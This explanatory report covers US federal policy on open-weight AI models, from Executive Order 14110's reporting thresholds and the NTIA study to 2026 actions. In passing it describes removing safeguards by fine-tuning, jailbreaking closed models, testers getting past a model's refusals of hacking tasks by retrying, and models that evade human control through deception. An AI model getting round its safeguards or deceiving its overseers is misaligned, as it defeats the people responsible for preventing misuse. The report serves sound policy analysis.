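# US federal policy on open-weight AI models, from Executive Order 14110 to the 2025 AI Action Plan

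## What open-weight models are and which federal bodies deal with them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models, open or closed, to report on their work, and directed agencies to study whether open release was dangerous. The Trump administration withdrew the order in January 2025, and its AI Action Plan of that July made the spread of American open models a federal goal. Neither administration banned the publication of weights. By mid-2026 the most capable open-weight models came from Chinese companies, and a good deal of federal work on open models now concerns them.

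### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and training adjusts them over many examples. *Background*, a chapter of the 2024 report on open weights by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that the model's design and the data matter too. But someone who has the weights and a modest amount of code to run them has a working model.

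The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send inputs and receive outputs through a website or an API, an interface that lets one program call another, but they do not get a copy of the model.

People often loosely call downloadable models "open-source". In software, the term means that anyone may read, alter and pass on the source code. Applied strictly to a model, it requires the training code and information about the training data as well as the weights, and many well-known downloadable models don't provide all of these. The Action Plan uses "open-source" and "open-weight" side by side and gives them one description, as the text reproduced in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* shows. The difference matters most to scientists, who can test a model using its weights but cannot see what data it was trained on.

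A developer can also choose an option between open and closed release, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or releasing components in stages so that problems show up before access widens. Some licenses forbid certain uses, though NTIA noted that developers find these restrictions hard to enforce.

### What publication changes

A company that downloads a model's weights can run it on its own machines or on rented ones. No data goes back to the developer, which matters to hospitals and banks. The company can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, such as text in a language that was scarce in the original data. Other changes need no new data. Quantization stores the weights as less precise numbers, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. All this costs far less than training from scratch. *How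 Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, counts it as a benefit that providers cannot change or retire a model that users already hold.

Fine-tuning also removes safeguards. Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can train them to stop refusing. A joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) put the cost of doing this to one Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees were arguing against reliance on Chinese models, but the British testers had even less trouble with safeguards. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused their hacking tasks, they got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

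Users can also bypass a closed model's safeguards, either by "jailbreaking" it with cleverly worded prompts or, if the developer allows it, by fine-tuning it through an API. But the developer can still watch for misuse, filter requests, ban accounts, fix weaknesses it learns of, and turn the model off. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

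Nobody can recall model weights that other people have already downloaded. A hosting site can take the files down, but users who have copies can keep sharing them. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. Copies also turn up in other products under new names, which makes them hard to trace. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks in August 2026 to strengthen safeguards, and acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

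### The definition in section 3(k)

Federal policy needed a name for the models that might be dangerous enough to matter. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, supplied "dual-use foundation model". The text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets five conditions in section 3(k), and a model has to meet them all:

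1. Its developer trained it on broad data, as opposed to, say, chess games alone.
2. It "generally uses self-supervision". In this kind of training the model learns to predict missing parts of raw data, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.
3. It has at least tens of billions of parameters. Parameters are, for practical purposes, the weights, so this is a minimum size.
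4. It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
5. It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

Three examples illustrate the fifth condition. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets. Or it might evade human control through deception or obfuscation, a danger that NTIA called speculative in 2024. The examples follow the words "such as", so other serious risks could also qualify.

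Section 3(k) applies to both open and closed models, but two parts of its wording bear directly on open weights. One is the phrase about easy modification, since users can fine-tune published weights. The other is the closing sentence, under which a model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against dangerous uses. A downloadable model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents is therefore still covered if it contains the relevant knowledge.

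The size condition is weaker because a model with eight billion parameters falls outside the definition however capable it is, and developers keep making small models more capable. The order also provides no test for "high levels of performance" or "serious risk", so a company could not tell from the definition alone whether its model qualified. For reporting, the order instead set a measurable initial threshold of 10^26 training operations for most models.

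NTIA used the definition in its own work. Its *Glossary* defines an "open foundation model" as a dual-use foundation model whose weights the public can obtain. The *Glossary* also notes that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly, without the size condition, and that not all such models have dual-use abilities.

### Marginal risk

NTIA's test for whether open weights deserve their own rules was marginal risk, meaning the risk added by making weights widely available, compared with closed models and other technology. Someone planning a crime, for example, can also get help from a closed model, a search engine or a library. The test has three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must also be greater than the risk from non-AI tools, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the section 3(k) definition. Finally, it must come from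 future releases, beyond the risk from open models already in circulation, because no rule can recall those models.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found it about as good at narrow hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released four months earlier. Since that level of hacking skill was already available, the skill itself adds little marginal risk. The added risk is that people can use an open-weight model without a company monitoring their requests or being able to close their accounts.

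The idea has broad support. NTIA cited favorable comments from groups as different as Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. But it is hard to apply before a model is released. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model's weights may arrive only after their release. NTIA recognized this difficulty, which shaped its advice to monitor open models rather than restrict them.

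### How binding each instrument is

Much of what the government has issued on open models obliges no private company to do anything. It is worth knowing which documents do.

A statute is the strongest instrument, because only Congress can make or repeal one. Executive Order 14110 took its definition of artificial intelligence from a statute, and that definition is still in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* although the order has been revoked. Congress had not moved beyond proposals on testing before release as of July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

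Agency rules bind companies too, within the powers a statute gives the agency. An agency normally publishes a proposal and takes comments before a rule takes effect, and many proposals never do. An interim final rule takes effect without that wait, and the agency takes comments afterwards. The Commerce Department used one in November 2026 to tighten restrictions on sales of AI chips to foreign data centers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). An agency can also direct an order at a single firm, as happened to Anthropic in June.

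An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Order 14110's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which the order only encouraged to take part. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying mainly to government. A president needs authority from a statute to impose requirements on companies. Biden based the order's reporting requirement for companies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense.

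Executive orders provide no funding, and the next president can cancel them. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Actions that agencies had already taken under it did not lapse automatically. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review all those actions (Federal Register, 2025).

Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) bind federal agencies and affect companies through contract terms. Carrying out an order through OMB can be slow. Cleary Gottlieb's *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America's Path to Global AI Leadership* describes an order issued alongside the Action Plan that gave OMB 120 days to write guidance on buying language models and agencies a further 90 days to adopt procedures.

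Ignoring voluntary guidance carries no penalty, but the guidance can become binding later if another instrument refers to it. Order 14110, for example, told companies to report the results of safety tests based on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had yet to write. The current review of advanced models is also voluntary. Trump's Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asks developers to let the government examine new systems for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline. The gap for open models seems deliberate. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House's framework exempts them. *Open weight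 models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as one for American companies' models and adds that the White House had no plans to publish the text.

Security advisories are not binding either. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. The agencies recommend defenses, but no firm has to adopt them.

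The AI Action Plan's section on open models, which the Open Source Initiative highlighted in *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, recommends actions for others to carry out. Interconnects judged that the executive branch has few ways to direct money or make rules, and that the plan's value lay largely in the signal it sent. The CHIPS and Science Act requires the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a technology strategy after each National Security Strategy. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the strategy dated August 2026 does not mention open weights in its 24 pages. The requirement to write a strategy does not give its contents the force of law.

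### Which body does what

- NTIA studied open weights for the president in 2024, and under the Action Plan it is to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls.
- NIST writes technical guidance and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models. Its subjects include DeepSeek's, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), and GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.
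- OMB sets the rules for how agencies use and buy AI.
- OSTP drafts national strategies and plans for federal research.
- The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which many agencies buy software, AI included.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research and runs the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power, data and models.
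- The Pentagon buys and runs models for military use. One of its agencies, the National Security Agency, leads the classified testing of models' cyber abilities.

### Main steps, October 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Step | Kind of instrument |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Order 14110 | Executive order |
| March 2024 | OMB issues rules on agencies' use of AI | OMB memorandum |
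| July 2024 | NIST publishes draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models | Voluntary guidance |
| July 2024 | NTIA publishes its report on open weights | Advisory report |
| September 2024 | BIS proposes a reporting rule for large training runs | Proposed rule |
| January 2025 | BIS puts export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models | Interim final rule |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump rescinds Order 14110 | Executive order |
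| January 23, 2025 | Trump signs Order 14179 and calls for an action plan | Executive order |
| April 2025 | OMB replaces the Biden-era rules on AI use and purchasing | OMB memoranda |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the January export rule | Agency announcement |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute at NIST becomes CAISI | Reorganization |
| July 23, 2025 | The White House releases the AI Action Plan | Strategy document |
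| September 30, 2025 | NIST announces CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek models | Evaluation |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs Order 14409 | Executive order |
| July 8, 2026 | CAISI completes its assessment of GLM-5.2 | Evaluation |
| August 4, 2026 | The White House meets technology companies on the review framework; Dahlkamp and colleagues report an exemption for open models | Voluntary framework |
| August 2026 | OSTP publishes its technology strategy | Strategy document |
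| September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI warn of distillation by Chinese companies | Security advisory |
| November 20, 2026 | The House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee report on Chinese models in the US economy | Congressional report |

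## The duty to report large training runs

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies building the largest AI models and from anyone with a computing cluster big enough to train one. No company needed permission to train a model or publish its weights.

### What the order asked for

The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose the duty under the Defense Production Act. It applied to companies developing potential dual-use foundation models and to those "demonstrating an intent to develop" one, so a company could owe a report before training began. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as the kind of company that would have to report. The text in the Federal Register lists what they owed:

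- current and planned training work, including how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Until NIST had written its guidance on red-teaming, companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, could be used to influence real or virtual events, or could copy or spread itself. Interconnects later described the order as grouping large open models with those "needing pre-release testing", but section 4.2(a) only required companies to share results, not to test before release.

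Separately, any individual or organization that owned a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

### The thresholds

Companies could not tell from section 3(k) alone whether they had to report, so section 4.2(b) required Commerce to set technical conditions and provided numerical thresholds to use until then. BIS, the Commerce bureau that took on the work, proposed some changes in September 2024.

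| What triggered a report | Order 14110, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations in one training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Capacity above 10^20 operations per second, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second; no single-site condition |

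An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The figure for models is the total number of operations used in training, known as training compute. The figure for clusters is a speed. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 in about eleven and a half days, though real clusters run below their theoretical maximum. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the period, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 530,000 of the chips would need a week to perform 10^26 operations.

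The threshold for biological models, which learn from data such as DNA or protein sequences, was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. A biological model with a few billion parameters could pass this threshold and still be too small to count as a dual-use foundation model under the order's own definition. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the interim conditions did not expressly require a model to meet this definition. BIS's proposal was clearer on this point, since any training run above 10^26 operations would trigger a notice.

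### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text in its training data can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. BIS's proposal also counted a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, and counting it as one would have halved a company's total.

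Meta released Llama 3.1 405B with open weights in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the threshold. Fine-tuning would not have made up the difference, because it usually adds around 1% to the compute of the main training run, according to Heim and Koessler's figures. Meta therefore did not have to report the model because of its compute, although it could still have had to report a large computing cluster or plans for a larger training run. To reach the threshold with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed to train on about 41 trillion tokens.

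The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and Llama 3.1 405B is well above that. The American threshold of 10^26 was meant to cover the next generation of models. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer would get from Llama's total to 10^26 in roughly eight months.

### The survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. It then proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, with a month for comments.

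Under the proposal, a company would email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix incomplete answers and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The questions would have to cover the order's subjects and a broad one that BIS added, which was other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing BIS.

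The rule would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organizations set up under US law, and anyone located in the United States. Its definition of "company" included universities and research centers. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the total paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year. The lower bound of zero is surprising because BIS had already run a compulsory survey, although it also noted that 10^26 operations was more than all or virtually all models then in use had needed. The Defense Production Act requires BIS to keep companies' answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense, so outsiders have little way to know what the survey found.

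### What it meant for a developer of open models

Under the proposed rule, an American company planning to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publish the weights would have had to notify BIS up to six months before the run, answer its questions, and update the answers each quarter. The company could then have published the weights whenever it liked, because neither the order nor the proposal required it to wait until officials had read the reports.

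The reporting questions suited closed models better than open ones because the order treated weights as something to protect from theft. A developer of an open model could describe how it protected the weights during training, but after release there would be nothing left to protect, and anyone with a copy would possess them. The order did not require companies to say whether they intended to publish the weights. BIS could have asked, because its proposal allowed questions beyond the listed topics.

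The reports could have given the government advance warning of dangerous models. When it announced the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the information would help ensure that models had limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors. If red-team results showed that a forthcoming open model gave real help with biological weapons, officials could have pressed the company to hold it back or started preparing defenses, but Section 4.2(a) gave them no power to block the release. They might also have learned of the results too late, since a company could finish its tests and publish the weights between two quarterly filings.

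People who modified a published model would mostly have had nothing to report. BIS's definition of training included fine-tuning, but the duty would have applied only to runs of more than 10^26 operations, and fine-tuning takes far fewer. Someone could have removed a model's safeguards and shared the result without coming near the threshold.

The proposal also did not reach a Chinese developer working in China. Section 4.2(c) of the order dealt with foreign developers indirectly, by telling Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models with potential for malicious hacking. Those rules would not have covered a foreign laboratory with its own data center, which is a serious gap now that Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

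### Is compute a fair measure of danger?

Training compute measures the effort that went into a model, and critics objected that it indicates too little about what the model can do. Omaar (2024) criticized the computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Interconnects, written by a researcher who works on open models, recalled much discussion of the "general uselessness" of compute thresholds as policy.

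A more detailed version of the objection is that developers can get around the compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos had identified. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a model it already has, or use more computing power when the model answers questions, which requires no extra training. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. Ansari also cites AI researcher Sara Hooker's view that compute and risk have no stable relationship.

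Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for danger. They defend the thresholds because a company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, at little cost, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the company's secrets. Tests of what a model can do are more informative, but nobody can run them until the model exists. A compute threshold also spares small firms, because runs of that size are very expensive. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute to pick out models for a closer look, but generally not to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, and approves of the order for mostly avoiding that use.

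This is a good answer to the concern about false alarms, since a harmless model above the line would have meant only some paperwork for its developer. Harmful models below the line are a more serious problem, especially if they are open, because the government would have had no notice of a release that nobody could reverse. Heim and Koessler replied in 2024 that a developer who cut compute to stay below the line would generally end up with a weaker model. That reply is less convincing now that developers get a good deal of a model's ability from longer reasoning and from software that lets it use tools. Ansari calls the idea that training compute determines capability false at the frontier.

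Ansari would keep training thresholds as an initial screen and add controls at the point of use. Those controls mostly depend on the cloud and AI companies that run models for customers, and Ansari treats open-weight models that people run on their own machines as a gap. The best time to ask questions about open models is therefore still before release, even if 10^26 is the wrong threshold for choosing which developers to ask.

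The order told Commerce to keep the threshold up to date, but whether to raise or lower it is not obvious. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same compute, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper computing lets smaller companies reach the threshold, and experience may show that models of a given size are safe, which are both reasons to raise it. BIS proposed to leave the main threshold at 10^26 and used the same figure in its January 2025 export controls.

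### Did the statute allow it?

The other main objection was legal and concerned the Defense Production Act. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), a summary of a news report, describes technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists attacking the Act's use to make companies disclose information about AI projects. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, says concerns about discrimination and job losses partly drove the order, and notes that its testing and reporting requirements drew on a Cold War defense law. The administration answered that AI posed a national security threat serious enough to justify using the Act.

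BIS gave a fuller defense in its proposed rule. The Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. BIS already used this power to survey other industries. It argued that makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products and would need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore had to know, in BIS's view, who was developing such models, whether they were reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could tamper with them.

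So far this resembles an ordinary industrial survey, apart from the demand for quarterly reports. But BIS also said the government needed to know about dangerous abilities, because adversaries might use the models to develop weapons. That is a different concern from whether American factories can supply the military. BIS connected the two by saying that the results would show where defense spending was needed to counter the danger. This last argument mattered most for open-weight models and was also the most vulnerable to the critics' objection.

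### How the duty ended

President Trump's Executive Order 14148 rescinded Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and this removed the basis for the duty. BIS had not finalized its rule, so the quarterly reports never began.

Commerce's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the proposal among rules at the final stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of a later agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not include it among pending, completed or withdrawn rules. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission does not show that Commerce formally withdrew the proposal.

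Rescinding the order did not change the Defense Production Act, and another president could try to use it in the same way. In December 2025, Congress moved the Act's expiration date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A new reporting duty under the Act would depend on Congress extending it beyond that date.

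## The NTIA study and its advice to monitor rather than restrict

The reporting duty applied to both open and closed models. Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110 dealt only with models whose weights are widely available. In it, President Biden acknowledged substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to consult the public and send him a report with policy and regulatory recommendations. NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, did this work. Section 4.6 did not require anyone to act on NTIA's recommendations.

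### The request for comment

The consultation opened on February 21, 2024, with NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), and closed on March 27. NTIA asked whether weights become "widely available" once 10,000 entities have them, or a million, and how long open models take to match closed ones. It also asked whether hosting services such as Hugging Face should carry models that fall short of safety standards, and whether anyone can regain control of weights already in circulation.

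NTIA (2024) received 332 written comments. After removing duplicates, *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) counted 326, including 241 from individuals, 30 from firms, 25 from think tanks and research groups, and 17 from non-profits.

Most commenters favored open models, though nobody has published a careful tally. Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, a newsletter post by someone who had also submitted a comment, used two language models to estimate the share, and both estimates were roughly 80%. The writer, who had no time to check this by hand, guessed that 70% was closer. Supporters ranged from the US Chamber of Commerce to the American Civil Liberties Union. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) argued from past disputes over encryption that restrictions would fail to contain the risks and would slow American companies. Many supporters were content for the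 most capable models to stay closed at first and for similar ones to become open later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell closed models, did not ask for restrictions on open ones.

Almost all supporters of restrictions were non-profits concerned with AI safety. Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) called for better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, and for keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) thought that the systems of the day probably could not cause a catastrophe, but it wanted to set a precedent for later ones that developers publish weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. AIPGWG's *Recommendations to NTIA on Open Models* (2024), from a group of AI policy scholars, took a position in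 between, praising open resources but accepting control of access where safety and security require it.

People who answer a federal notice are not a representative sample of the public. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47% opposed it and 30% did not know. She also complains that NTIA barely referred to the comments in its final report. That is too harsh, because the endnotes quote dozens of commenters by name, but NTIA did not say how commenters were divided on restrictions.

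### What NTIA found on harms and benefits

NTIA published its findings in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on July 30, 2024. The report judged each danger by its marginal risk.

On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help than the internet did. Information may not be the main obstacle, since someone with a design still needs materials, laboratory equipment and skill. NTIA was more concerned about future models that learn from confidential or specially selected weapons data, or that reason much better over many steps. It also singled out biological design tools, which can produce new designs instead of repeating published facts. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had supplied an example of how other people can try to add abilities that a developer leaves out of an open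 model. Less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

NTIA was unsure how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks. Criminals may have used Meta's open Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details, but other attack tools were free online, and hackers might not think it worth rebuilding their methods around AI. NTIA expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and other attacks that rely on tricking people. Defenders benefit too, because a company can run an open model on its own sensitive network data, and software owners can use the same models as attackers to find flaws in their software. This part of the assessment has dated quickly, as the British tests of GLM-5.2 in 2026 show.

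The firmest evidence of harm concerned sexual images. People were already using open image models to make child sexual abuse material and intimate pictures of real people without their consent. The training data for one of these models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, included some abuse material. The volume of images threatened to overwhelm police and online platforms' moderators, and NTIA concluded that open models had raised the risk above that from closed models and older technology. But NTIA used 10 billion parameters as the lower limit for a dual-use foundation model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million, and NTIA knew of no open image generator above the limit, so the clearest harm came from models outside the study's scope. It is also hard to count this harm as a marginal risk of larger models, because NTIA's own test excludes harms that smaller models cause equally well.

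The evidence on other harms to society was weaker. In January 2024 someone used a closed voice-cloning model to imitate President Biden in calls telling New Hampshire voters to stay home, so political fakes did not depend on open weights. Researchers disagreed about disinformation, because getting people to see the material may be harder than producing it, and a model does not help with that. Discrimination was a concern because users can remove a developer's protections against bias. But no developer, open or closed, had found a way to eliminate bias, and NTIA called for more research.

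NTIA also considered how foreign governments might use American open models. Many of these models were then more advanced than most closed models from other countries, so a rival's military could use them to avoid the cost of training its own and to get around American limits on chip sales. But OpenAI had told NTIA that it had disrupted state-linked hackers who used ChatGPT, which suggested that adversaries would use closed models too. If other countries built on American open models, the United States would also have more influence over technical standards, and its allies would have another reason to cooperate.

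Much of the remaining benefit went to people who cannot train a large model. Academics can study a model's inner workings, outside auditors can check a developer's safety claims, and start-ups can build products without depending on a competitor's API. NTIA did not expect open weights to increase competition much among the makers of the most advanced models, because computing power is unevenly spread. Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds.

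### Why the evidence fell short

NTIA could not tell from this evidence whether open weights did more harm than good overall. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

NTIA admitted that its study offered "relatively little insight" into future models, because most of the research covered models already released. Even a perfect forecast of a future model's abilities would not have been enough to determine its marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with the open model and the risk without it. Nobody had established, for example, how much easier it would be to get weapons advice by modifying a future open model than by jailbreaking a future closed one.

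NTIA also argued that a ban would make it harder to learn about models, since researchers, regulators and companies learn by working with them. This argument is persuasive against a complete ban but less so against milder measures, because vetted researchers could still study a model whose weights the public could not download. NTIA listed that arrangement among its own options.

### Three options

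NTIA compared three options. The first was to restrict the publication of weights through bans, export controls, licenses or compulsory staged release. This might keep dangerous biological models from amateurs and slow rival countries' progress. But it would also make models harder to inspect, hinder safety research and perhaps drive investment and talent abroad. If other countries kept publishing comparable models, the danger would remain. Some commenters added that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts have held that it protects open-source software.

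The second option was to monitor models and build the ability to respond. This would give the government more time and let it adopt narrower measures later. But it would be expensive for the government and a burden on small companies, and compulsory disclosures could expose trade secrets. If done badly, it could waste money while reducing the risk only slightly.

The third option was to accept openness or promote it, for instance through subsidies and purchasing rules. Developers would face the least regulation, and academics might regain some of the ground they had lost to companies, but the government would have less chance to understand the risks or prepare for them.

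NTIA chose monitoring but also adopted part of the third option by backing support for open research. In its press release, NTIA (2024), it wrote of "embracing openness", but in the report itself it said that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks.

### Collect, evaluate, act

The first of the program's three steps was to collect evidence. NTIA wanted officials to encourage audits of advanced closed models, and to require them where the law allowed. Abilities tend to appear in closed models first, so these audits can indicate what open models may later be able to do. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) observed that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. The government was also to decide which dual-use foundation models should be tested before their developers published the weights, and to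 release as much of the results as possible.

Officials would then keep a portfolio of possible dangers, including unlikely ones. Each would have one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. Some indicators would be technical, such as whether an AI agent can manipulate things outside the computer, or how open models compare with closed ones on complex tasks. Others would be social, such as how many people have adopted a system or how easily someone can buy the materials for a weapon.

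The second step was to evaluate the evidence, mainly by measuring what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Among commenters, the Center for AI Policy put the gap at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to eight or ten. Meta said no general estimate was possible.

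NTIA also wanted better ways to identify important models than training compute and parameter counts, which go out of date. Llama 3 8B, too small to meet the order's definition, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. NTIA listed other factors, including a model's training data, range of tasks, measured abilities and the number of people it affects.

The third step was to act once an indicator crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The most severe option was for the government to forbid all public access to a model, including through an API. It could instead allow API access but forbid publication of the weights, limit access to certain users, or make hosting sites remove restricted files. NTIA suggested that existing export law might authorize some of these restrictions, or that Congress could, but it did not examine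 the legal questions in detail. Other responses, such as controls on laboratory materials, better phishing filters and help for victims of abusive images, would not restrict the weights.

An appendix works through one danger, that AI enables more people to make a weapon. It has two indicators, the level of training a person needs in order to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. Each combination leads to a choice of responses:

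| Where someone can get the materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | A, B or C | A, B or C | A, B or C | B or C |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | A, B or C | A, B or C | A or B | B |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | A, B or C | A, B or C | A or B | No action |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | A | A | No action | No action |

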